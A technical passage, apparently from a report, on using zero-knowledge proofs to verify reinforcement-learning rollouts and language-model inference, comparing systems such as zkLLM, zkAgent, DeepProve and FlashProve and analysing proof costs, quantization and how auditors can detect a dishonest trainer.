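For such a system, the statement to prove needs an age limit, A. When the trainer uses a rollout to update version k, the rollout may come from any version from k − A to k. Checking this takes little computation, because version numbers are small integers and the auditor already has the commitments in order. The trainer can keep the exact version secret and prove only that it lies in the allowed range.

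The age limit also lets a trainer cheat by leaving an unwanted rollout in the buffer until it is too old to use, which has the same effect as deleting it. A proof that the arithmetic is correct would not show whether the delay was deliberate. The simplest defence is to number every rollout when it starts and require the trainer to report each one as either used in a batch or expired. An auditor can then check how many expired and whether their scores differ from the rest. Kojic and colleagues also generate about 1.5 times as many rollouts as they need and discard groups in which every answer has the same score, so a proof that the trainer followed this rule would have to cover roughly 6,100 rollouts per update instead of 4,096.

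### Rollouts that span two versions

New weights can also arrive while a rollout is still in progress. In Mellum 2's system, the model simply continues with the new weights, so one rollout may contain text from two consecutive versions. The proof then needs a version tag for each range of tokens. If v(t) is the version that applies at position t, the sampling equation becomes

yₜ = Sample(logits(Wᵥ₍ₜ₎, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), uₜ, T, p)

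where v(t) never decreases along the rollout and always lies between k − A and k. Suppose version 41 writes tokens 1 to 6,000 and version 42 writes tokens 6,001 to 10,000. With an age limit of two, the trainer may use this rollout to update version 43, but not version 44, because its first part would then be three versions old.

The equation doesn't specify whether to recompute the key-value cache when the weights change, at which point the values stored for earlier tokens still come from the old version. Kojic and colleagues recompute them after every change, so the probabilities for token 6,001 are exactly those that version 42 assigns after the first 6,000 tokens. If the software kept the old values, the rest of the rollout would come from a hybrid that matches neither committed version.

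Recomputing the old values gives the cleaner claim but takes more computation to prove. The prover has to run version 41 over the first 6,000 positions and version 42 over all 10,000, or 16,000 positions in total. Keeping the old values requires running only one version at each position, or 10,000 in total. A relation could describe this hybrid precisely, and the trainer could prove it, but the auditor would have to accept text that no single policy would have produced. Either rule can work if the trainer declares it in advance, but a proof built for one will fail on honest rollouts generated under the other.

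A trainer could also cheat by choosing afterwards where a rollout switches to the new policy. Even with the random numbers fixed, switching at token 6,000 may produce a different ending from switching at token 5,000, so the trainer could try thousands of switch points and keep the best ending. To prevent this, the trainer should commit to the unfinished text when generation pauses, and the random numbers for the continuation should depend on a value the auditor reveals only after that commitment.

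*RollVerify* adds a further complication by cutting some paused rollouts. After each update, the software divides each token's new probability by the recorded one and measures how far the ratio is from 1. If the average distance over a segment (the tokens from one version) reaches 0.01, it cuts the rollout at the start of that segment. It also cuts at any single token where the distance reaches 2, which means the token's probability has at least tripled.

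This rule is preferable to an age limit. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on fresh rollouts scored 29.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Resuming old rollouts without any filter reduced the score to 19.5%, and an age limit of one step raised it only to 21.2%. Discarding every rollout whose average drift exceeded 0.005 brought the score back to 29.9%, but wasted so much text that training took more compute than the ordinary method. Cutting rollouts instead of discarding them let an 8-billion-parameter model match the accuracy of ordinary training in 57.5 GPU-days instead of 98.1.

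An auditor can check the age limit far more easily than the drift rule. Every cut lets the trainer throw away text and sample again, so the trainer must prove that the drift rule required the cut. A cut at a single token adds little work if the software recomputes its cached values, because the proof already involves running the new weights over all the text before that token. A cut based on a segment's average adds more work, because the trainer must also run both versions of the policy over the discarded text.

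The trainer must also keep each version until the proofs that depend on it are complete, which may be long after newer versions have replaced it. A full BF16 copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB, so 300 versions take 4.2 TB. Miahi and Belilovsky's method sends only the changed weights, which reduces each version after the first to about 140 MB and still allows exact reconstruction. All 300 versions would then fit in less than 60 GB.

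## Proving the model's computation, and what published timings measure

Once the trainer has committed to a policy version, it has to prove that that version's weights produce the claimed logits for a given rollout. The proof must cover every layer of the transformer's forward pass. Sun and colleagues built zkLLM for this, using sumcheck and lookup arguments. Most later systems use similar methods, and many papers quote zkLLM's timings, sometimes incorrectly.

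### One layer as integer arithmetic

Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, the token's activations, and returns a new list of the same length. In Llama 2, the steps are:

1. Normalization scales each token's list to a standard size.
2. Attention multiplies the lists by three weight matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V. It computes a score for every pair of tokens (the matrix QKᵀ, divided by a constant), applies softmax to each row of scores, and uses the results as weights for averaging the rows of V. A layer does this many times in parallel with smaller matrices, in units called heads, and a further weight matrix combines their outputs.
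3. A skip connection adds the layer's input to the result.
4. After a second normalization, a feed-forward network applies more weight matrices with a non-linear function in between, and another skip connection follows.

Before the first layer, an embedding table turns each token into a list of numbers. After the last layer, the model normalizes the lists a final time and multiplies them by one more weight matrix, the output head, to produce logits.

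zkLLM scales the activations by 2¹⁶ (65,536) and rounds them, just as it does the weights, so 0.02 becomes 1,311. The product of two such integers is too large by another factor of 65,536, so the prover must divide and round again after each multiplication. Field division is no use for this (modulo 11, 7 divided by 2 is 9). The prover instead supplies a quotient Z′ and a remainder R for each value Z, and proves that

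Z = 65,536 · Z′ + R

with R between −32,768 and 32,767. The equation needs only field arithmetic, and a lookup argument proves the range.

This rounding hardly affects the model's predictions. Sun and colleagues measured perplexity on samples of web text. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Llama-2-13B's perplexity rose from 6.520 to 6.528, and none of the eight models they tested had an increase of 0.1 or more.

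### Matrix products

Suppose the prover claims that C = AB, where A holds the activations and B the weights. Recomputing every entry of C would be as much work as the original multiplication. The verifier instead picks random points u and v, and the two parties check a single equation:

C̃(u, v) = Σᵢ Ã(u, i) · B̃(i, v)

The tilde marks the polynomial extension of a table. In effect, u combines the rows of A into one row using random coefficients, v combines the columns of B into one column, and the right-hand side multiplies that row by that column. If even one entry of C is wrong, the equation almost certainly fails.

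This check takes the prover little work compared with the multiplication. With 2,048 tokens and a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the multiplication takes about 34 billion products. Mixing the rows and columns uses each entry of A and B once, about 25 million entries, and sumcheck handles the remaining sum of 4,096 terms in 12 rounds. Each field operation is slower than an ordinary one because it works on numbers of about 255 bits, but Sun and colleagues note that proving a matrix product can still take much less time than computing it.

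Sumcheck leaves the verifier with two unproved values, one of Ã and one of B̃. The prover proves the value of B̃ by opening the commitment to the weights at the point where B̃ is evaluated. The value of Ã depends on the activations that entered this step, so the prover must prove it as a claim about the preceding step's output. The proof therefore runs backwards, from the logits to the tokens. A skip connection needs no sumcheck. The extension of a sum is the sum of the extensions, so the verifier splits the claim into one claim for each term.

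*zkLLMPoT* spells out a check that the claim one step passes down is identical to the claim the step below it proves. Without this check, the proofs could all be valid but concern unrelated numbers. For OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, the proof of a 512-token forward pass links 1,926 separate arguments in this way.

### Lookups for the non-linear functions

Exponentials, inverse square roots and activation functions need a different method. Sun and colleagues' lookup argument, tlookup, checks a hidden list S against a public table T with an identity between two sums of fractions:

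Σᵢ 1 / (X + Sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ / (X + Tⱼ)

mⱼ is the number of times that table entry Tⱼ occurs in S. If S is (2, 0, 2) and T is (0, 1, 2), both sides equal 1/X + 2/(X + 2). If S contained a 5, the left side would have a term 1/(X + 5), which no choice of counts could produce on the right.

The verifier tests the identity at one random value of X:

1. The prover commits to the list S and the counts m.
2. The verifier picks a random number β.
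3. The prover commits to the inverses Aᵢ = 1/(β + Sᵢ) and Bⱼ = 1/(β + Tⱼ).
4. One sumcheck proves that these inverses are correct and that the sum of all Aᵢ equals the sum of all mⱼBⱼ.

The prover has to fix the counts before seeing β, because otherwise it could pick false counts that balance the equation for that one value of β. Each inverse is independent of the others, so a graphics processor can compute millions of them at once, whereas many earlier lookup arguments had to process their entries in sequence.

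When the table contains input–output pairs for a function, the verifier picks a random α, and each pair (x, y) becomes the single number x + αy, which the prover then looks up. A wrong pair is extremely unlikely to match an entry. In *zkLLMPoT*, the verifier builds the public table, because a prover who chose the table could substitute a different function.

A proof of normalization uses one sumcheck for the sum of squares of each token's activations, a lookup for the inverse square root, and a second sumcheck for the final multiplication. The lookup adds little work because it handles one value per token instead of one per activation.

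### Softmax

Softmax is the hardest function to prove because each output depends on a whole row of scores, and a table of every possible row would be too large. Sun and colleagues' method for attention, zkAttn, replaces softmax with exponentials of single numbers, then splits those numbers into digits so that small tables suffice.

Subtracting the same number from every score in a row does not change the softmax. The prover subtracts

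ẑ = ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

after which the exponentials already sum to one and no division is necessary. All the shifted scores are zero or negative. The prover writes each one as minus a string of digits and uses the rule exp(−a − b) = exp(−a) · exp(−b) to look up each digit in its own table and multiply the results. The logarithm in ẑ would be awkward to prove, so the prover leaves it unproved and shows instead that each row of outputs sums to one.

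For example, the prover stores a row with the scores 2.00, 1.31 and 0.47 in hundredths, as 200, 131 and 47. The shift is 2.54, or 254 hundredths. Each digit position has a table of ten exponentials, in thousandths. The arrows below show the lookups.

| Score | After the shift | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Product | Exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | −54 | 0 → 1,000 | 5 → 607 | 4 → 961 | 0.583 | 0.582 |
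| 1.31 | −123 | 1 → 368 | 2 → 819 | 3 → 970 | 0.292 | 0.292 |
| 0.47 | −207 | 2 → 135 | 0 → 1,000 | 7 → 932 | 0.126 | 0.126 |

For the first score, the tens table gives exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 and the units table gives exp(−0.04) ≈ 0.961, which multiply to 0.583. Three tables of ten rows each replace one table of 1,000 rows. The reduction is far larger in zkLLM, which uses five digits with 65,536 possible values each, so a single table would need 2⁸⁰ rows. The lowest three digits represent differences too small to matter, so zkLLM treats their exponentials as 1 and proves only that the digits are in range.

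The three products add up to 1.001. The verifier has to accept any sum close enough to one because of rounding, which gives the prover some freedom. A shift of 255 instead of 254 would give a sum of about 0.99. With a tolerance of 1%, both shifts pass, although they lead to slightly different outputs. Sun and colleagues set their margins so that the total error is about 0.01, which they compare to the rounding error of the 16-bit numbers that language models normally use.

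Being free to choose the shift is harmless when a regulator wants to know which model gave an answer, but a dishonest trainer could try different shifts in many rows, see how the logits move, and keep a combination that changes a borderline token. A proof for rollouts should therefore fix the shift by a rule, such as using the smallest shift for which the row's sum does not exceed one. Proving that the next smaller shift would make the sum exceed one would take roughly a second set of lookups for every row.

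### What zkLLM's timings cover

Sun and colleagues timed zkLLM on one A100 graphics processor with 40 GB of memory, using texts of 2,048 tokens. These are five of their eight models:

| Model | Prover time | Proof size | Verifier time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 73.9 s | 141 kB | 0.34 s | 1.9 GB |
| OPT-1.3B | 221 s | 147 kB | 0.90 s | 3.7 GB |
| OPT-13B | 713 s | 160 kB | 3.71 s | 22.9 GB |
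| Llama-2-7B | 620 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s | 15.5 GB |
| Llama-2-13B | 803 s | 188 kB | 3.95 s | 23.1 GB |

OPT-13B has 104 times as many parameters as OPT-125M, but proving its computation takes only about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues explain that the intermediate computations differ less between models than the parameter counts do, and that larger tables keep the processor busier. These times do not include committing to the weights.

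In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) ran the public zkLLM code on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and measured a proof time of 388.3 seconds for Llama-2-7B. This is 37% less than the original figure, but they do not state how long their text was. Their own method, timed on the same machine, worked on tables with 64 rows, so the text in the zkLLM run may have been much shorter than 2,048 tokens. The rerun confirms that the code works and that proofs take minutes, but it is not evidence of a speedup.

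Sun and colleagues summarize their result as a proof of the "entire inference process" in under 15 minutes. The time they report, 803 seconds, is for proving a forward pass over all 2,048 positions of a finished text. A prompt of 48 tokens and an answer of 2,000 would fit into one such pass, so the proof would take about 13 minutes. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking a model's output with less computation, instead treats the 803 seconds as the time for one generated token. It multiplies that time by 2,000 tokens to get 18 days of proving, adds 23 days of commitments, and credits the calculation to an earlier paper, TOPLOC. The estimate for the commitments is also wrong, because the same commitment to the weights serves every token. *DiFR* also reports that another system, by Chen and colleagues, needs 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, but that figure may also be for a whole forward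 pass, and it remains uncertain until someone checks what it covers.

The 13-minute proof would still not show that the model generated the text, because zkLLM proves the forward pass but has no component for the random draw of a token.

### Does zkLLM prove the whole forward pass?

Gailly and colleagues dispute that zkLLM covers even the whole forward pass. They call their DeepProve the first efficient end-to-end system and write that zkLLM "focuses exclusively on specific components of the inference pipeline", giving softmax as an example. By contrast, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes zkLLM as an end-to-end proof and adds that DeepProve uses techniques from zkLLM.

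The design of zkLLM covers more than softmax. Sun and colleagues give methods for matrix products, activation functions and normalization, and explain how to assemble them in reverse order into one proof. The code is less complete. Its Llama 2 example has separate programs for normalization, attention, the feed-forward network and the skip connections, which the user runs once for each layer. It has no step for the embedding table, the final normalization or the output head, so it ends with the activations of the last layer and doesn't compute the logits.

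According to the instructions, Sun and colleagues produced the published timings mainly with an earlier version of the code, which they used to measure "the overhead of each component". They later rewrote it to show all the components working together. The prover and the verifier run side by side in the same programs, and they say that turning these into a secure product would require "a systematic re-design of the entire system". Gailly and colleagues are therefore wrong about the scope of the design but largely right that zkLLM is not a finished end-to-end system. The missing steps after the last layer are a small gap, since the output head accounts for at most 1.5% of the proving time in *zkLLMPoT* and the final normalization is only one of 81 in Llama-2-13B.

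A more serious reason to doubt that 803 seconds is enough for a complete proof is the number of attention scores. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers with 40 heads each, so a text of 2,048 tokens produces 40 × 40 × 2,048², or about 6.7 billion, scores. In the written protocol, the prover commits to all five digits of every score, about 34 billion numbers. Sun and colleagues needed 986 seconds to commit to 13 billion weights. At that speed, committing to the digits alone would take over 2,500 seconds, three times the reported total. Skipping the scores that the causal mask sets to zero would halve this time, but it would still exceed the reported total. The prover may have a faster way to commit to small numbers, but the paper does not describe one. Until someone times a complete proof, 803 seconds is best treated as optimistic.

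### Newer systems

*zkLLMPoT* reports timings on the same kind of processor, an A100 with 40 GB, but for texts of 512 tokens. The proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The paper calculates these totals by adding separate measurements for each type of operation, taken on made-up inputs of the right size. In the larger comparison across models, some values for the non-linear functions are interpolated from other sizes. It is unclear whether the totals include the commitments to activations, which the prover must make anew for every text.

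For the four smaller models, softmax took 56% to 64% of the total proving time. All the matrix products with weights together took only 4.1 to 6.0 seconds, normalization took 2.6 to 3.1 seconds, and the activation functions took 3.0 to 5.0 seconds. Multiplications by weights dominate the arithmetic when a language model is used ordinarily, but they account for one of the smaller shares of proving time. A trainer who wants faster proofs would therefore gain more from a model with fewer attention heads than from one with fewer weights. For example, proving the attention-score computation took 4.6 seconds for a model with 12 heads and 10.3 seconds for one with 32.

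*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately. The prover commits to the activations at every boundary between layers, and the same commitment serves as the output of one proof and the input of the next, so many machines can work on different layers at once. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 activations per token, compared with 768 in GPT-2 and 5,120 in Llama-2-13B. At a width of 128, one layer took 94 seconds on a CPU. At 256, the proof of a complete layer ran out of memory. The often-quoted 68 seconds per layer for GPT-2 is a projection for GPUs based on another project's speedups.

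Wang lists zkLLM's tables as 8-bit, although they have 2¹⁶ entries, and incorrectly claims that zkLLM has no public code. The first error matters more because Wang presents NanoZK's 16-bit tables as a 256-fold improvement over zkLLM's.

GPT-2 is also the only model that the *zkGPT* code supports. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, reports proofs in under 25 seconds, and Wang lists 21.8 seconds on a processor with 32 threads. According to Gailly and colleagues, this timing covers a partial implementation for a single token.

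The paper on zkPyTorch, a compiler from the company Polyhedra, gives a proving time of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core. This is a true per-token figure, but it is hard to interpret. The paper describes no experimental setup, as the technology company noze points out in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. At 150 seconds per token, 1,000 tokens would take more than 41 hours, but Polyhedra's *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* describes a way to prove several tokens together, so proving time may grow more slowly than the length of the text.

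| System | Model and length | Hardware | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (Sun and colleagues) | Llama-2-13B, 2,048 tokens | one A100 | transformer layers, measured by component | 803 s |
| zkLLM, rerun by Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, length not stated | one RTX 3090 | the public code | 388 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters, 512 tokens | one A100 | main operations, timed separately and added up | 41–59 s |
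| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion parameters, 512 tokens | one A100 | the same, partly interpolated | 131 s |
| NanoZK (Wang) | one layer of width 128 | one CPU | attention and feed-forward network | 94 s |
| NanoZK (Wang) | one layer of width 768 | GPU, projected | attention and feed-forward network | 68 s |
| zkGPT (Qu and colleagues) | GPT-2, one token | 32-thread CPU | partial forward pass | 22 s |
| zkPyTorch (as reported by noze) | Llama-3 8B, per token | one CPU core | not described | 150 s |

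Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) extend the modular approach in *OpenLLM* with a library of reusable proofs for single operations, which a developer can combine for any model. Each proof is a file that the verifier can check without exchanging messages with the prover. They claim better performance than earlier end-to-end systems, but the abstract gives no timings to compare with the others.

Only zkLLM and *zkLLMPoT* are similar enough to compare directly, and the comparison shows little progress in speed. For OPT-1.3B, *zkLLMPoT* took 58.8 seconds for 512 tokens. Multiplying by four to match zkLLM's 2,048 tokens gives 235 seconds, slightly more than zkLLM's 221. For 13 billion parameters, the same calculation gives 522 seconds, against 713 to 803 for zkLLM. The limited progress is unsurprising, because *zkLLMPoT* reuses zkLLM's code for basic arithmetic on graphics processors.

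Even this comparison favors the newer system, because a text four times as long has 16 times as many attention scores. A rollout of 8,192 tokens, the limit in Tan's small experiment, has 256 times as many scores as a text of 512 tokens. If softmax takes more than half of the proving time at 512 tokens, it will take nearly all of it for long rollouts, unless the prover uses a more efficient method for attention.

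## One proof for the whole rollout instead of one per token

The most direct way to prove a rollout is to make a separate proof for each token, showing that a forward pass over the text so far gives the claimed logits for the next position. For a transcript proof, the prover instead waits until the rollout is complete, runs the model once over the whole text, and proves that pass. zkAgent, DeepProve and FlashProve all take this approach. For rollouts with thousands of tokens, this can cut proving time from days to minutes.

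### What separate proofs cost

To prove token 500, the prover needs the attention keys and values of the 499 tokens before it. If it recomputed them for each proof, every proof would cover the entire text so far. For a rollout of 512 tokens, the proofs would together cover 1 + 2 + … + 512 = 131,328 positions, about 257 times as many as a single pass over the rollout. For 8,192 tokens, the factor would be about 4,100.

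The prover could also commit to each token's keys and values once and refer back to them in later proofs, much as generation software uses its key-value cache. Each proof would then cover only one new position, but for Llama-2-7B the prover would have to commit to 262,144 numbers per token, since each of the 32 layers has a 4,096-number key and a 4,096-number value. Gailly and colleagues describe a similar choice for systems that encode the generation loop itself, where either the equations grow with the square of the text's length or the prover has to model reads and writes to memory, which also takes a lot of computation.

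Even when the prover carries the keys and values forward, each proof still takes a fixed amount of work, mainly to process the weights. In the earlier example of 2,048 tokens and a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, weights made up nearly 17 million of the 25 million numbers the prover had to process. A proof for a single token also involves all the weights, so 2,048 separate proofs would involve 34 billion numbers, and sumcheck would no longer save any work compared with the original multiplication.

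Measurements of FlashProve suggest how large the fixed overhead can be. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The prover ran on one H100 graphics processor and handled requests of up to 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it proved 17.41 tokens per second for a single request and 111.23 for a batch of 24. At those rates, one full-length request takes about 59 seconds and a batch of 24 takes about 221 seconds.

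These two times fit a fixed time of about 52 seconds plus 7 seconds per request. This formula predicts 503 seconds for a batch of 64, close to the 531 seconds implied by Razzaq's figure for that batch. If every one-token proof included the same fixed 52 seconds, proving 1,024 tokens separately would take nearly 15 hours instead of one minute. The real time might be shorter, because a single token uses only a small part of this model.

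### Why one pass is enough

The causal mask keeps a transcript proof from being circular, even though the prover feeds the model the text that the model is supposed to have written.

Let hₗ(t) be the activations at position t after layer l, with h₀(t) as the embedding of token t. Because of the mask, each layer computes hₗ₊₁(t) only from hₗ(1), …, hₗ(t). The embedding h₀(t) depends only on token t and its position, so h₁(t) depends only on tokens 1 to t, and the same holds for every later layer. The logits at position t are therefore the same whether the text stops there or continues for another 8,000 tokens.

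If the text in the transcript proof satisfies all the equations, it matches the text that an honest run would generate step by step from the same weights, prompt, settings and random numbers. When the two texts agree on the first t − 1 tokens, they have the same logits for token t, so the sampling rule selects the same token. By induction, the two texts are identical. As long as the random numbers were generated honestly, the honest rollout is therefore the only text that satisfies all the equations.

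Software for running language models already relies on the same property. In speculative decoding, as described by the open-source project vLLM (2026), the large model checks several drafted tokens in one pass and can accept more than one of them without changing how its output behaves.

The proof has to enforce the mask. Otherwise, a prover could let an early position use information from the end of the text, and the equation for token 10 would depend on token 500. The mask is the same for every text of a given length, so the verifier can work it out without help from the prover.

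The causal mask could also save work within a GRPO group, where all the rollouts start from the same prompt. The activations at the prompt's positions are identical in every rollout, so one proof for the group could cover them once. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and eight answers of 1,000 tokens each, the prover would handle 9,000 positions instead of 16,000.

The induction shows that the equations are the right ones, but the proof system must also enforce them. FlashProve's developers proved its completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that they wrote one verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++, and that the two agreed on every test proof. The developers do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and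 the running code all match. The prover has no formal checks. An error in the prover cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights.

### Rounding that depends on later tokens

The induction assumes that nothing at position t depends on later tokens. The way a system rounds its numbers can violate this assumption even if the mask is correct.

To turn activations into integers, the software divides them by a scale and rounds the result. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, give the basic formula for b-bit integers:

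scale = (largest absolute value in the table) / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

With 8 bits, the divisor is 127. Static quantization fixes the scale in advance using sample texts, whereas dynamic quantization computes it from the values in the current run.

If the software uses one dynamic scale for a whole text, a later token can change the quantized value at an earlier position. Suppose the largest activation in the first ten tokens is 1.27. The scale is then 0.01, so an activation of 0.374 at position 5 becomes 37, which represents 0.37. If token 11 produces an activation of 12.7, the scale in a pass over the finished text is 0.1, and the same activation becomes 4, which represents 0.40.

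An honest rollout could now fail, because the logits in the proof differ from the ones the model used during generation. The proof also loses soundness. The equation for token 6 depends on token 11, so the induction no longer works, and more than one text might satisfy all the equations. A dishonest trainer could search those texts for one it prefers.

Giving each position its own dynamic scale would restore the equivalence, because that scale doesn't depend on later positions. The prover would then have to show, at every position in every layer, that it found the largest value and divided by the right number. Yoon and colleagues warn that computing new scales during the forward pass can make a proof take substantially more computation. They call a scheme "statically compilable" if all its operations, constants and lookup tables are fixed before the input arrives.

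Static scales take less computation to prove, but choosing them from sample texts cannot guarantee that every later activation will fit within the range. An unusual prompt might produce a value that is too large, and unless the equations cover that case, an honest rollout has no valid proof. This is worse in training than for a chatbot, because a trainer who can plausibly say that some rollouts were impossible to prove has an excuse for leaving them out of the batch.

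In zkAgent, Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing scales that depend on the weights but not on the text. They call the scheme "unconditionally complete", meaning an honest run has a valid proof whatever the input.

The weights can be enough to set the scale, although zkAgent's exact rule may be different. Normalization scales a list of d activations to a mean square of 1, so as a vector it has length √d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, multiplying it by a row of weights w gives a result no larger than √d · ‖w‖. GPT-2's lists have 768 numbers, so a row of length 1.5 can't produce a value above about 41.6. (The learned gain and offset that follow normalization would change the bound but not the principle.) A scale of 41.6 / 32,767, or about 0.0013, therefore fits every possible result into 16 bits. But actual values are usually far below this worst case, so they use only a small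 part of the range and lose some precision.

In reinforcement learning, scales of this kind may change at every update. The auditor would then need proof that each set of scales was derived from the committed weights, because a trainer who could adjust the scales freely might be able to change which token is sampled when the choice is close.

Yoon and colleagues measured how much accuracy nine models, including Qwen2.5-14B, lose when they use fixed integer ranges and lookup tables. Lowering the precision of the activations reduced accuracy more than lowering the precision of the weights. In several large models, the main problem was the lookup table for the inverse square root in normalization, and making that table more precise brought the models close to their original performance. The tests kept attention scores in floating point, so they do not show the effect of rounding those scores.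 If the trainer also uses the integer model to generate the rollouts, lost accuracy makes the policy slightly worse but does not make honest proofs fail.

### Using the same arithmetic in both places

The transcript must also come from the same arithmetic as the proof. A transcript pass may add numbers in a different order from step-by-step generation, which can change the result in floating point. For example, BF16 has no number between 256 and 258, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Chips usually add in higher precision, which shrinks these differences but does not remove them.

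Integer addition gives the same result in any order, so a step-by-step run and a transcript pass give identical logits as long as both round at the same points and no value overflows. However, Yoon and colleagues observe that the software in existing proof systems is built for making proofs, mostly in C++ and Rust, and lacks the acceleration that language models need to run quickly. A trainer who wants exact proofs would first need a fast version of the integer model for generation, since generation already takes up much of each training step.

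Proving ordinary floating-point arithmetic exactly would avoid the need for a separate model, but according to Yoon and colleagues, it would take more than 1,200 times as long as proving a suitable integer version.

### Results from zkAgent and DeepProve

Wang and colleagues tested zkAgent on GPT-2 with a transcript of 512 tokens. Proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds in total, and verification took 0.42 seconds. The proof covers the steps from looking up the token embeddings to decoding. In a separate test on a real run of a coding assistant, the complete proof took 99.74 seconds and verification 0.28 seconds. Their abstract does not state the hardware for either test.

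The zkAgent paper reports that zkAgent proves 767 times faster than zkGPT and cuts verification from 4,361 seconds to 0.42. This implies that zkGPT needs about 307 seconds per token. Gailly and colleagues put zkGPT at around 0.05 tokens per second, or 20 seconds per token, which is close to the 22 seconds in Wang's NanoZK paper. If zkGPT takes 20 seconds per token, zkAgent is about 50 times faster. The 307-second figure may include proving the growing prefix again for every token, in which case much of the 767-fold gain comes from replacing 512 proofs with one. Different hardware could also account for part of the gap.

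DeepProve has similar speed. Gailly and colleagues report 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, or 0.34 seconds per token, and 86 tokens per minute for Gemma 3, a newer family of open models from Google. Verification takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. The documentation for their code gives lower rates, 67 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 27 for Gemma 3, on a server with 24 processor cores and 504 GB of memory. It does not specify which size of Gemma 3 they used. The lower figures are safer for planning because the documentation states the machine and text length used.

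The documented version of DeepProve proves each step up to the choice of the most likely token. Its timings therefore cover deterministic generation, whereas GRPO samples each token of a rollout at random. FlashProve's timings also leave out a full check of the sampling rule.

| System | Model and text | Hardware | Total time | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 512 tokens | not stated in the abstract | 205 s | 0.40 s |
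| DeepProve (documentation) | GPT-2, 512 tokens | 24-core CPU, 504 GB | 7.6 min | 0.89 s |
| DeepProve (documentation) | Gemma 3, 512 tokens | 24-core CPU, 504 GB | 19 min | 2.2 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, one text of 1,024 tokens | one H100 | 59 s | 0.057 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | one H100 | 221 s | 0.009 s |

FlashProve is by far the fastest of these systems, even though its model is thousands of times larger than GPT-2. The only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

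### How cost grows with length

The cost of a transcript proof for T tokens has roughly the form

C(T) = F + aT + bT²

A single proof for a rollout of T tokens takes F + aT + bT² work, where F is the fixed work of handling the weights and lookup tables, a is the work for each position, and b is the work for each pair of positions in attention. The work per token is F/T + a + bT, which falls as the rollout gets longer until T reaches √(F/b), and then rises.

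Proving a short text on its own is therefore inefficient, but a trainer can spread the fixed overhead by proving many together, as FlashProve does. Batching does not reduce the last term, because tokens in one rollout do not attend to tokens in another.

For long rollouts, the answer depends heavily on how much of the work comes from attention. Suppose softmax takes 60% of the proving time at 512 tokens, roughly as in *zkLLMPoT*'s measurements, and grows with the number of attention scores, while everything else grows with the number of tokens. At 8,192 tokens, 16 times the length, the total is then higher by a factor of

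0.6 × 256 + 0.4 × 16 = 160

or 10 times as much per token. For OPT-1.3B, the 58.8 seconds at 512 tokens would become about 2.6 hours on one A100. This is an extrapolation, not a measurement. The exact behaviour of the other 40% hardly matters, since the total would still be 154 times as high if that part did not grow at all.

The same formula predicts about 660 seconds for OPT-1.3B at 2,048 tokens, but Sun and colleagues reported 221 seconds for zkLLM at that length. Either the extrapolation is too high or the reported time leaves out some of the work. The number of committed digits suggests the second explanation.

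Figures from a start-up called Attestable, reported in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, point to much slower growth. For Gemma 4 31B on one H100, the company proved 53 tokens per second for a single text of 16,000 tokens and 77 per second for a batch of four 4,000-token texts. Both runs had the same number of tokens, so the difference should mainly reflect the length of the texts. The text that was four times as long took 1.45 times as much time per token to prove.

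Fitting the formula to these two results gives about 11 milliseconds per token regardless of length, plus 2 milliseconds per token for attention at 4,000 tokens or 8 at 16,000. At these rates, going from 512 to 8,192 tokens would multiply the total time by about 21, compared with 160 in the extrapolation from *zkLLMPoT*. Part of the gap may come from the model. Earlier Gemma models limit attention in most layers to a window of recent tokens, so the number of scores in those layers doesn't grow with the square of the length, and Gemma 4 may do the same.

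Attestable calls its figures alpha results, and as of August 2026 it had not named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the test. noze also quotes the company as saying it quantizes the linear operations dynamically, so the equivalence with step-by-step generation depends on whether each position has its own scale. The results are still useful evidence that the quadratic term can be small. But a range of 21 to 160 for the factor is too wide to plan with, so a trainer should measure its own model at two lengths before budgeting for long rollouts.

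### Memory and multiple machines

Attention also determines how much memory a proof of a long transcript needs. At 8,192 tokens, one attention head in Llama-2-7B has about 67 million scores. Storing each score as a zkLLM field element, which is about 255 bits long, takes 2.1 GB per head, 69 GB per layer of 32 heads, and 2.2 TB for all 32 layers. Leaving out the scores that the mask sets to zero halves these numbers, but splitting each score into digits increases them.

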